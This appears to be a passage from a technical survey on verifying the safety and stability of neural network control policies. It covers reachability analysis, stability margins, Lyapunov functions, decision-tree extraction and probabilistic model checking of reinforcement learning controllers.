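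The collisions do not have this limitation, because Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks. They prove that repeatedly refining the grid eventually produces either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the unrounded one. If the proof comes first, the unrounded system may still be unsafe. A designer can make the proof apply to the aircraft by installing the rounding step in it, which Bak and Tran expect to reduce performance slightly.

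The analysis could also miss collisions because it checks for them only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend the proof to the moments between checks.

The study did not analyse the original table, so it is unclear whether the collisions come from errors in the compression or from faults already in the table. Running the backward search on the table could settle this, since the method only needs to know the advisory in each cell. The exact compressed table of Boniol and colleagues would be a natural starting point. The networks came from an early prototype, so the results do not show that a current version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

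An earlier forward analysis proved safety for HCAS, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as an open-source proof of concept inspired by such prototypes. The analysis fixed both aircraft's speeds and took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's method analyzed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds, or at most about two processor-hours on their server. But the earlier method could also account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

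### Proving the safe actions first

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an envelope, a set of rules for which actions are allowed in each state. A separate proof about the dynamics shows that any policy that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The verifier then only has to prove that the network's action is always within the envelope. This is a proof about a single decision, so the method doesn't need to follow sets of states through the network.

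For the robot, the envelope might allow any movement towards the wall that is shorter than the remaining distance. The robot then never reaches the wall, however many movements it makes. The network moves the robot half the remaining distance, so its output is within the envelope for every positive x, and no error accumulates over time.

The difficulty is finding the envelope. For vertical collision avoidance, earlier researchers had already proved one safe. The 2024 paper reports that checking a network against an envelope can be more efficient than following the closed loop. If an envelope is stricter than necessary, a safe network may fail the check.

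### Training a policy that is easy to verify

Training can make a policy both safer and easier to verify if the reachable sets are part of the objective. The bounds on these sets are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient methods can adjust the weights to move the sets away from obstacles.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) adds a penalty to an ordinary reinforcement learning objective whenever a computed set overlaps an unsafe region. The method first trains the policy for safety over one step, then two, and so on. It records starting regions that came close to failing at earlier steps, so that later training does not make the policy unsafe there. If one network cannot be verified as safe from every starting state, the method trains more networks for the remaining regions and chooses between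 them at the start of each run.

The table shows the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state in a chosen region, alongside the number for the best of five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning.

| Task | State variables | Best existing method | Wu and colleagues | Networks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 steps | 80 steps | 1 |
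| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 13 steps | 50 steps | 2 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 steps | 50 steps | 4 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 steps | 50 steps | 2 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 4 steps | 15 steps | several |

These horizons are short in real time. The quadrotor simulations advance by 0.02 seconds per step, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues tested their policies over full 500-step episodes from ten million sampled starting states for each task and found no violations.

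Some policies trained by the existing methods were also safe in nearly every simulation, even though the verifier could prove very little about them. One kept the planar quadrotor clear of moving obstacles for 500 steps from 99.6% of sampled starts, but the verifier could not prove 50-step safety for any part of the starting region. Training for verifiability lowered the average reward in lane following to 214, compared with 383 for the best existing method. In the other tasks, the reward was similar or slightly lower.

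Computing the bounds during training is slow because a 20-step bound involves 20 copies of the policy and the dynamics. Wu and colleagues reduce the time by splitting the horizon into shorter stretches and starting each from the box at the end of the previous one. For 20 steps, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one region from 152–187 seconds to 20–26 seconds on the three tasks with fewer than twelve state variables. Restarting from a box discards some relationships between variables, but training also favours policies whose boxes stay small.

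*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) leaves out the reward and trains entirely on the reachable sets. The objective favours sets that approach the goal and penalises sets that overlap obstacles or have a large volume. In one comparison, two policies for a simple wheeled vehicle behaved almost identically, but the one trained with a heavier penalty on volume had much tighter computed reachable sets. How easy a policy is to verify therefore depends on its weights as well as its behaviour.

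The vehicle has three state variables, and the computed sets reached the goal in 24 steps without touching an obstacle. For a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, the sets did so in 20 steps of 0.4 seconds, 8 seconds in all. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated the gradients numerically.

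One of these experiments also led to a proof without a time limit. The computed set after 23 steps lay entirely inside the set after 22 steps, so once the vehicle is in the earlier set it can never leave. This invariant set was 5.5 units long, while the goal was one unit across. The vehicle therefore stays near the goal, but the proof does not show that it stays inside it. (Lyapunov functions offer another way to prove properties for all future times.)

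### Larger systems

Manganaris and colleagues note that early tools combining network verifiers with existing reachability software often produced very loose reachable sets. Precision has since improved, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still called scalability the central obstacle in *Closing the Loop* (September 2026). Pushing sets through the loop one step at a time loses too much precision, and methods that write the whole loop as a mixed-integer programme cannot handle large networks.

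CLIPPER, a program by Akinwande and colleagues, represents the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the network and the dynamics for each time step. This keeps the links between steps, which would be lost if the possible states at each step were enclosed in a separate box. CLIPPER encloses the nonlinear parts of the dynamics between linear bounds. For example, if air resistance is proportional to the square of a speed v between 0 and 2, then v² lies between 2v − 1 and 2v, a gap of 1. For speeds between 0 and 1, it lies between v − 0.25 and v, so halving the range reduces the gap to a quarter of its size. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER either splits the range of a state variable in this way or splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases. It can bound many cases in parallel on graphics processors. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools.

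*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward sets with two kinds of backward set. Suppose the robot may slip by up to 0.1 metres in either direction at each step. A robot between 0.2 and 1.8 metres from the wall is certain to be within 1 metre of it after the next move, and a robot up to 2.2 metres away might be. If that 1-metre zone is the goal, the proof may count only the states that are certain to reach it, but if the zone is dangerous, the proof must include every state that might. Combining the two directions can shorten the calculation, because a forward set that lies entirely within the states certain to reach the goal needs no further steps.

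Direct analysis still doesn't scale to very large networks. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) estimates that reachability analysis works only for policies with hundreds of neurons, while the planners it studies have millions. It therefore relies on a small controller that follows the planned path and has a certified limit on its tracking error. If that limit is 20 cm, a path that stays more than 20 cm from every obstacle is safe, however the planner produced it. The method can check paths hundreds of steps long, but each new path needs its own check.

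### What each proof assumes about the environment

A proof about trajectories is only as reliable as its model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues state that the dynamics must be known or the model must include every way they could behave. Chaudhury and colleagues meet this condition by using exact equations of motion without disturbances. Wu and colleagues replace the equations with a small two-layer neural network, with 6 to 16 neurons per layer, and treat it as the true environment, so their proofs do not account for the difference between the network and a real car or drone. CLIPPER and FaBRIC let the user add a set of possible disturbances at every step.

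Even a small disturbance can invalidate a proof that leaves it out. In the original model, the robot never reaches the wall. But if it starts 1 metre away and slips 0.1 metres forwards at every step, it is 0.4 metres away after one step, 0.1 after two, and hits the wall on the third. A verifier that included slips of this size would find the collision. But if the engineer allows for much larger slips than actually occur, the sets grow and the proof may fail for a policy that is safe in practice.

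The policies in these proofs also receive the state directly, as a few numbers. In 2021, Everett listed realistic perception, such as cameras, among the open problems. A proof for a camera-based policy would need to model every image the camera could produce in each state.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, estimate reliability instead of seeking a proof that covers every case. They use reachability tools to check individual trajectories under inaccurate observations, then combine the results according to how often each task occurs. They tested the method on real robots. The estimate depends on the assumed task frequencies, so a robot given different work needs a new one.

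## Stability margins and Lyapunov functions

Most reachability proofs cover a limited number of steps and a single model of the environment. Older tools from control engineering address both limits. A stability margin measures how much a closed loop can change before it becomes unstable. A Lyapunov function proves that the loop settles at a target state and stays there permanently.

### Gain, phase and disk margins

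Suppose a policy has to keep a deviation x near zero. At each step it chooses a correction u:

u = −0.7x

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without the correction, x would grow by 20% per step. With it, x halves at each step, because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. A motor that is stronger or weaker than expected multiplies the correction by some factor k, so each step multiplies x by 1.2 − 0.7k. The loop is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which gives a gain margin of k from 0.29 to 3.14.

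Delay can also destabilize the loop. If the policy acts on the measurement from one step ago, x still dies out, but with a delay of two steps, x oscillates with growing amplitude. The phase margin expresses the tolerance for delay as an angle, here 56°. The critical oscillation advances 36° per step, so the loop tolerates a delay of about 1.6 steps.

A real motor may be both stronger and slower than its model, which changes the loop's gain and phase together. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, point out that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable after a very small change in both at once. The disk margin covers such combinations by representing each change as a complex number, whose length is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. The margin is the size of a disk of these numbers within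 which the loop stays stable. In the example, the disk crosses the real axis at 0.32 and 3.14, so allowing for combined changes narrows the safe range of gain very little. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) extends the idea to systems with several actions that may all change together, while classical margins typically cover changes to one action at a time.

Stability margins suit actions that vary in amount, such as order quantities, better than choices such as whether to run or replace a machine, which have no gain to scale. A shop that normally orders the full shortfall to bring its stock back to a fixed level could order k times the shortfall instead, and its stock would still settle for any k between 0 and 2. But if deliveries take an extra day and the shop ignores items already on their way, ordering the full shortfall (k = 1) makes its stock keep swinging above and below the usual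 level.

### Doyle's example

The policy above is optimal if each step costs 0.56x² + u². When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the optimal policy is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. In continuous time, an LQR has guaranteed stability margins, a textbook result. The loop stays stable if the action is anywhere from half as strong as expected to arbitrarily strong, or if its phase shifts by up to 60°.

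This guarantee requires the policy to observe the whole state. If the policy receives only noisy measurements of part of it, the optimal solution is a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model and corrects the prediction with each measurement, and then applies the regulator to the estimate. In *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), John Doyle showed that these controllers have no guaranteed margins, so an optimal one can be arbitrarily close to instability.

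Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reinforcement learning has the same problem. They used a version of Doyle's example with ten steps per second. The system is unstable without control and has two state variables, but the policy can measure only one.

The policy was a linear controller with four parameters. It kept two numbers in memory, updated them with each measurement, and used a weighted sum of them as its action. The search ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random starting points and kept the best result.

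| | Optimal LQG controller | Policy found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain margin | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | ±0.070° | ±0.331° |
| Disk margin | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

(A disk margin of m means that the disk crosses the real axis at 1/m and m.)

The search came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, but the resulting control loop becomes unstable if the motor is 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than expected. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that a policy like this could work in a simulator but fail on the real machine, or work on one robot but fail on another of the same type.

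In the second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, cost was a poor guide to the disk margin. The optimal controller had a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.009. In 25 training runs, the best policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085 and disk margins between 1.013 and 1.31. Policies with fairly similar costs therefore tolerated anywhere from about 1% extra gain to at least 31%.

### Noise and scaled actions

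Training with stronger random pushes, which control engineers call process noise, may not make a policy more robust. In Doyle's example, more process noise makes the margins smaller. The noise enters the loop from outside, and a linear loop's stability does not depend on it. Designing the controller for stronger noise only makes it react more strongly to each measurement.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the policy's action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b during training. This changes the loop itself, so a policy that becomes unstable at slightly higher gain does badly in some of the training runs. They tried values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 trials at each value. The disk margin and the cost both rose with b, and the same happened with the flexible aircraft.

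Changing the reward can also help, though the right change is hard to guess. In Doyle's example, the more heavily the reward penalises deviations, the smaller the margins become.

The small margins come from the objective, which does not reward a margin and whose optimum has almost none. Sampling error cannot explain them, because Venkataraman and Seiler calculated exact gradients from the model instead of estimating them from simulated runs, and neither can anything peculiar to neural networks. Training a network with memory on the same reward would also push it toward small margins. But the experiment does not show how small the margins of typical neural policies are. Ordinary training may stop further from the optimum, and many neural policies observe the full state, so Doyle's result does not apply to them. The experiment also does not show that scaling the action works as well for a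 large network.

Even when a policy observes the full state, gain and phase margins cover only certain kinds of model error. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that a policy trained on the LQR cost may still fail to stabilise a system that differs from its model. They train linear policies on the average of an exponential of the cost, so that bad runs count far more than good ones. The optimal policy for this objective is also optimal in a game against an adversary that chooses the disturbances.

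That policy keeps the loop's amplification of disturbances below a chosen number γ. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability under any model error that amplifies signals by a factor of at most 1/γ, because a signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop. For example, if γ = 5, the model error may amplify signals by a factor of up to 0.2.

### Measuring a margin by experiment

An engineer can estimate a margin without a model by weakening, strengthening or delaying the policy's actions until the loop fails. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, start the system near its target, multiply every action by a factor or delay every measurement, and check whether the state stays within a small box. A binary search finds the limit in few experiments, about four for 16 possible delays. The method works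 for any policy, including a neural network, because it only requires running the loop.

They applied it to a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. A training program searched for policies with both a high return and a large margin, and they picked one from the middle of the trade-off range. Each policy was a linear controller with four weights. They trained five policies per method in simulation and tested each five times on the real pendulum. The table shows how often the pendulum fell.

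| Test on the real pendulum | Trained for return only | Return and delay margin | Return and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate change | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise in the motor | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise in the sensors | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Pendulum 2 g heavier | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin worked better because it was less noisy to estimate. They also trained one policy per method directly on the hardware. With 9 g of extra weight, the pendulum fell in all five tests of the return-only policy and in none of the other policy's tests. In a test with 5 g of extra weight and added noise, neither policy failed, and the return-only policy had a slightly higher return.

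These estimates have no formal guarantee. The researchers accepted a gain or delay if the policy passed five runs of five seconds each. By the calculation used earlier for random testing, five successes rule out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Some policies that appeared stable over five seconds were unstable in longer simulations. The runs also start near the target, so they do not show how the loop behaves after a large push.

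### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Experiments sample a few trajectories, while a Lyapunov function covers all those that start in a region. It assigns each state a number V(x), which behaves like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the target is x = 0, the conditions are:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(x′) ≤ ρV(x), for some ρ below 1

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) uses this form of the last condition, in which ρ also limits how slowly the loop settles. With ρ = 0.9, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

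The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop settles at the target. If the Lyapunov conditions hold wherever V is at most c, a trajectory that starts in this set can never leave it, because V never rises. The whole set therefore lies in the region of attraction. This result holds for any number of steps because each step starts from a state the proof already covers.

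A barrier function proves safety instead of convergence. It is positive in every permitted starting state and negative or zero in every unsafe state, and if it is positive now, it is still positive after the next step. The robot from the previous section, which halves its distance x to a wall at each step, has the barrier function h(x) = x. If x is positive, x/2 is too, so the robot never touches the wall. Bounding the network and the robot with separate intervals could not prove this for even two steps.

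As Marzari and colleagues describe, engineers also use barrier functions at run time to modify or reject actions that would break the condition. If the barrier or Lyapunov function is itself a trained network, it also needs to be verified.

### Replacing neurons with inequalities

For a linear system with a neural policy, one can often find a Lyapunov function by replacing each neuron with an inequality that it satisfies. Take the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Its output w always lies between 0 and its input v, so

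w(v − w) ≥ 0

This quadratic constraint describes a family of functions that includes tanh, so a proof that holds for the whole family also holds for the actual network.

Consider a policy with one neuron:

x′ = 1.2x − tanh(x)

We can write tanh(x) as sx, where the slope s depends on x. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 − s, so V = x² falls if s is above 0.2. The constraint above allows any s from 0 to 1, which is too broad for a proof. But if x stays between about −5 and 5, s stays above 0.2 and the proof succeeds. In this example the region is exact, because outside it the state grows by more than the policy's largest possible correction.

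Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do this for whole networks. Bound propagation gives each neuron's input range, and from this they compute slopes α and β between which its output must lie. They then look for a quadratic V and non-negative weights λ that satisfy, for every nonzero combination of state and neuron outputs,

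V(x′) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

For the real network, every term in the sum is at least zero, so V must fall. The analyst finds V and λ by solving a semidefinite programme, an extension of linear programming in which some of the unknowns form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. Standard solvers do this efficiently. A further condition keeps the certified region inside the range where the slope bounds are valid. A wider range allows a larger region but loosens the bounds, so the analyst has to try several ranges.

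Yin and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables. The policy was a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by policy gradient. The dynamics contain a sine and a limit on the motor's torque, and they accounted for both with further constraints. The method certified an ellipse of starting states, all within 42° of upright. Beyond about 72°, gravity overcomes the motor's full torque, so no policy could hold the pendulum still. It is unclear how much of the gap between these angles comes from the proof and how much from the policy.

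The proof can be conservative because it treats neurons as varying independently when they actually vary together. Suppose the one-neuron policy above used two neurons to compute the same action, as −2 tanh(x) + tanh(x). An analysis that treats them separately must allow for a low slope in the first and a high slope in the second. It can certify at most the states between about −1.5 and 1.5, although the policy's behaviour is identical and the true region still extends to 5. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) also identifies conservatism as a drawback of this kind of representation.

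Jin and Lavaei's *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* derives its quadratic constraints from bounds on the network's partial derivatives instead of from individual neurons. Yin and colleagues also extend their method to uncertain systems. They describe time delays or missing dynamics with the same kind of constraint, and the proof holds for every disturbance that satisfies the constraints. They demonstrate this on car steering with an uncertain actuator.

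### Training a network to have a margin

Junnarkar and colleagues use quadratic constraints to certify a disk margin. They include the possible changes in gain and phase in the same calculation as the neurons, so one Lyapunov function accounts for both. Repeating the calculation with disks of different sizes finds the largest margin the method can prove for a given network.

They also train networks to meet a required margin. After each PPO step, their program checks whether it can still certify the margin. If not, it moves the weights to those of a nearby network that it can certify.

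The test system was a flexible rod standing on a cart. The required disk margin guarantees stability for gains from 0.70 to 1.43 and phase shifts of up to 20°. The table shows approximate average rewards over three training runs, out of a maximum of 4,000.

| Policy | Guaranteed margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks without constraints | none | 3,000 each |
| Network with constraints | yes | 2,250 |
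| Linear controller with constraints | yes | 1,500 |

Requiring the margin reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still achieved 50% more reward than a linear controller with the same guarantee. Aviation regulations in the United States include margin requirements, so the comparison is relevant to engineers who have to meet them. However, the guarantee applies to a simpler model, in which the rod is rigid and the force has no cap. The simulator used to train and run the policies had a flexible rod and capped the force at 20 newtons.

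### Learned Lyapunov functions

In strongly nonlinear systems, a quadratic V may certify only a small region, so researchers often train a second network to represent V. Training penalises this network at sampled states where V does not decrease. When a verifier finds a counterexample, that state can be added to the training data and training can continue.

A policy's value function is a natural starting point. If it counts future costs without discounting, it falls at every step by the cost of that step. With a discount factor γ, the Bellman equation gives

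V(x′) = (V(x) − cost) / γ

For γ = 0.99 and V(x) = 100, V falls only if the step cost is more than 1. A value function from reinforcement learning may therefore rise in some states even if the loop is stable.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a trained correction to the value function and relax the condition so that V may rise at some steps if it falls on average over several. For example, the sequence 10, 11, 8, 9, 6 would be acceptable because V falls by 2 over every two steps. They report certifying existing policies on standard control benchmarks.

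### Checking the function over a region

After training, a verifier has to check that V decreases over the whole region. Verifiers work on boxes, but the set where V is below c can have any shape. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* therefore certifies the part of the set that lies inside a box. For every state in the box, the verifier has to prove either that V is at least c, or that V decreases and the next state is still in the box. Without the requirement on the next state, the system could leave the box and reach states where V hasn't been checked.

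The check involves the policy, the dynamics and V together, so it is harder than checking the policy alone. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) proposes bounding the second derivatives of smooth networks, which limits how far they can deviate from a linear approximation.

Even an accurate verifier cannot prove that V decreases everywhere near the target. In the one-neuron example, V is 0.000001 at x = 0.001. If the verifier's bounds are off by 0.00001, it cannot determine whether V decreases there. Splitting the region into smaller pieces does not solve this, because one piece always contains the target, where V cannot decrease.

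*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) leaves out a small set around the target where V is below some level, so its proof shows only that the state reaches this set. Another solution is to approximate the loop near the target by a linear one and calculate its eigenvalues, which determine whether small deviations die out. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for an iron ball held at a fixed height, a system with three state variables. The largest real part of any eigenvalue was −7.48, so in the linear approximation even the slowest-fading deviation shrinks by more than 99.9% in a second. The solver dReal checked the Lyapunov conditions in the rest of the region. V also fell in many states outside the certified set, which suggests that the true region of attraction is larger.

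### Existing policies and jointly trained ones

Yin and colleagues' proofs and Long and colleagues' main results concern existing policies. If such a proof fails, the policy may be unstable, V may be badly chosen, or the bounds may be too loose. Training the policy and certificate together avoids some of this difficulty by adjusting the policy until a proof succeeds. Long and colleagues also did this, and their relaxed condition gave larger certified regions than the classical one. However, a jointly trained certificate does not apply to a policy that a company already uses.

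| Source | System | State variables | Origin of the policy | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 2 | trained first, certified afterwards | settles from an ellipse within 42° of upright |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Rod on a cart, rigid model | 2 | trained to satisfy the proof | gains of 0.70 to 1.43, phase shifts of up to 20° |
| *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* | Iron ball | 3 | designed from measured data | settles from a set where V is below a limit |
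| *VNN-COMP 2026* | Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | trained together with V | V falls between two chosen levels |

The last row is a test problem from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which compares general-purpose verifiers. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion so that most verifiers can handle the problem, which means a proof covers only the approximation. Marzari and colleagues also list a 2024 method by Yang and others among those that check learned certificates. They class it as sound, but as complete only under conditions such as exhaustive case splitting.

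These systems are small, and *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* states that even the strongest verifiers are hard to scale to higher-dimensional systems because their bounds become too loose.

Some joint methods do not use a verifier. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) adds to SAC and PPO a Lyapunov function that can be learned from data collected by earlier versions of the policy. The paper reports better performance on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor.

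Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, train a policy, a Lyapunov function V and an adversary together. Their theorem requires V to fall on average over the states the closed-loop system visits, and they estimate this average from samples. V could still rise in some of those states, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof that V falls at every state in a region.

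In simulation, the policy nevertheless balanced a pole on a cart after shocks four to six times the maximum force it could apply, although disturbances in training never exceeded about a quarter of that maximum. It also kept the pole up in most tests with different pole lengths and cart masses, whereas an LQR controller soon failed as these parameters moved away from the values it was designed for.

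## Converting a network into an explicit policy

Tabular methods need a policy whose actions a program can list. An engineer can get such a list by training a decision tree or short program to imitate the network, or by querying the network in every reachable state of a finite model. The engineer can also divide the states into regions before training, so that the network treats all states in a region alike.

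### Imitation by a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of threshold tests, such as whether a wear gauge reads above 0.5, with an action at the end of each branch. The simplest way to copy a network is to record its actions while it runs and fit a tree to the records. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these can lead to states that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. DAgger, an older imitation method, runs the tree itself, records the action the network would take in each state the tree reaches, adds these records to the data and fits a new tree, repeating the process for many rounds.

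DAgger counts every disagreement with the network equally. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V and Q are the network's values, so the weight is the loss from taking the worst action once in s and following the network afterwards. VIPER samples its training examples in proportion to their weights, which makes the tree most accurate where a mistake could lose the most reward.

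Suppose a tree is too small to copy a network in all of 100 equally common states. One candidate tree is wrong in ten states, and each mistake lowers the reward by 1. Another is wrong in only one state, but that mistake lowers the reward by 200. DAgger would choose the second tree because it agrees with the network 99% of the time, even though it loses 20 times as much reward. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a policy that differs from the optimal policy in one state earns no reward, while a policy that differs in almost every state earns nearly the maximum.

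Policy gradient methods often produce no Q-values, in which case VIPER uses the logarithm of the network's probability for each action instead. This measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may be a poor guide to the cost of a mistake. When the machine from earlier sections is worn, running it once instead of replacing it costs 0.76. If the network replaces it with probability 0.99, the state's weight is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. Further training that raises the probability to 0.9999 doubles the weight to 9.2, but the cost of the mistake stays the same.

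### What the trees made it possible to prove

The table shows four of the trees from the 2018 study. In the simplified Pong game, a wall replaces the opponent. The half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return | What the authors checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | local robustness at five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | the paddle never misses the ball |
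| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | nothing |

For Atari Pong, DAgger needed a decision tree with 7,967 nodes to play perfectly. Each leaf of such a tree assigns one action to a box of states, so a program can find the nearest state with a different action by measuring the distance to every box. This took less than three seconds per state. On a separately trained network, the network verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the same states and timed out after an hour on a fifth. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove anything about whole games.

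The simplified game had a known model, so the constraint solver Z3 could check the tree against it. The tree had played perfectly in testing, but Z3 found a starting position from which it could lose. When the ball was close to the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could fail to reach it in time. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the error, as did lengthening the paddle, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. Correcting one action in a network is harder because changing its weights also affects its actions in other states.

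The original network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others. The proof therefore covers only the tree, and either the tree or the network may be safe when the other is not.

The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the dynamics. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove stability for a cart-pole controller that stays in place, they found that neither the tree nor the network was stable, although both had perfect returns. They obtained a stable tree by imitating a controller from control theory instead of a network.

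Later work has found weaknesses in VIPER and extended it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree performs poorly when a tree cannot approximate the network well. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents.

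### A verified program as a fallback

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL, a method that keeps the network and adds an explicit policy. This policy is a short program that applies a different linear formula in each part of the state space. It comes with a proof that it always keeps the system within a set of safe states.

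At each step, a monitor computes every state that the network's action could lead to. If all of them are in the safe set, the system takes the network's action. Otherwise, it takes the program's. Training alternates between improving the network by policy gradient and fitting a new program, with a new proof, to the combined policy.

The guarantee covers the combination of network, monitor and program, so nobody has to verify the network itself. It requires correct worst-case bounds for the environment and a safe initial program supplied by the engineer. The combined policy can perform better than the program alone, because the program acts only when the monitor rejects the network's action.

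### Querying the network in every reachable state

If the environment is a finite MDP, a program can list the network's actions exactly. The tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) starts at the initial state and queries the network for an action. It adds every state that this action can lead to, along with the transition probabilities, and repeats the process for each new state until none are left. The result is the induced Markov chain. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes quantities such as the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

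In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to the maintenance of three bridges. The table combines results from both papers.

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake | 17 | 14 | falls into the water: 18% |
| Driving a taxi | 8,576 | 252 | runs out of fuel: 0% |
| Maintaining three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | a bridge fails within 20 years: 3.55% |
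| Avoiding collisions, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | expected time to a collision: 471 steps |
| Avoiding collisions, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | expected time to a collision: 546 steps |
| Avoiding collisions, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | the model checker failed |

The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. The bridge policy, trained by PPO, has four layers of 512 neurons, and building and checking its chain took 51 seconds. The guarantee applies to the network itself, with no loss of performance, but it holds only within the finite model. Gross invented most of the rates at which the bridges deteriorate, so 3.55% is not an estimate for real bridges.

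Model checking the full MDP showed that the lowest achievable probability of failure was zero. Gross describes the network's 3.55% failure probability as slightly above this minimum, but in a safety-critical application the difference could be decisive. However, the reward also penalised spending, so a policy that never lets a bridge fail might earn less reward.

Gross then changed what the network observed. When the network always received a date in the last four years of the plan, the probability of failure rose to 7.5%. The network had learned to do less effective maintenance near the end of the plan, since it receives no penalty if a bridge fails after year 20. In another test, the network received bridge 1's condition as one of three levels instead of ten, and the probability of failure barely changed. Precise inspections of that bridge therefore made little difference to this policy's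 safety.

A computed probability can still mislead if the property is badly chosen. The probability that the maintenance budget ever reaches zero was about one in a million, which Gross interprets as conservative spending. But the budget is 10 for each four-year period and the network's most common action costs 4, so two such actions leave 2, which is too little for a third. The simulator then substitutes the first action the budget allows, which appears to be doing nothing. The budget can therefore be too low for the chosen maintenance without ever reaching zero.

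COOL-MC requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random. The Markov chain must then include the outcomes of every action the policy might choose. A softmax output gives every action a positive probability, so the chain may include every state of the MDP that any policy could reach.

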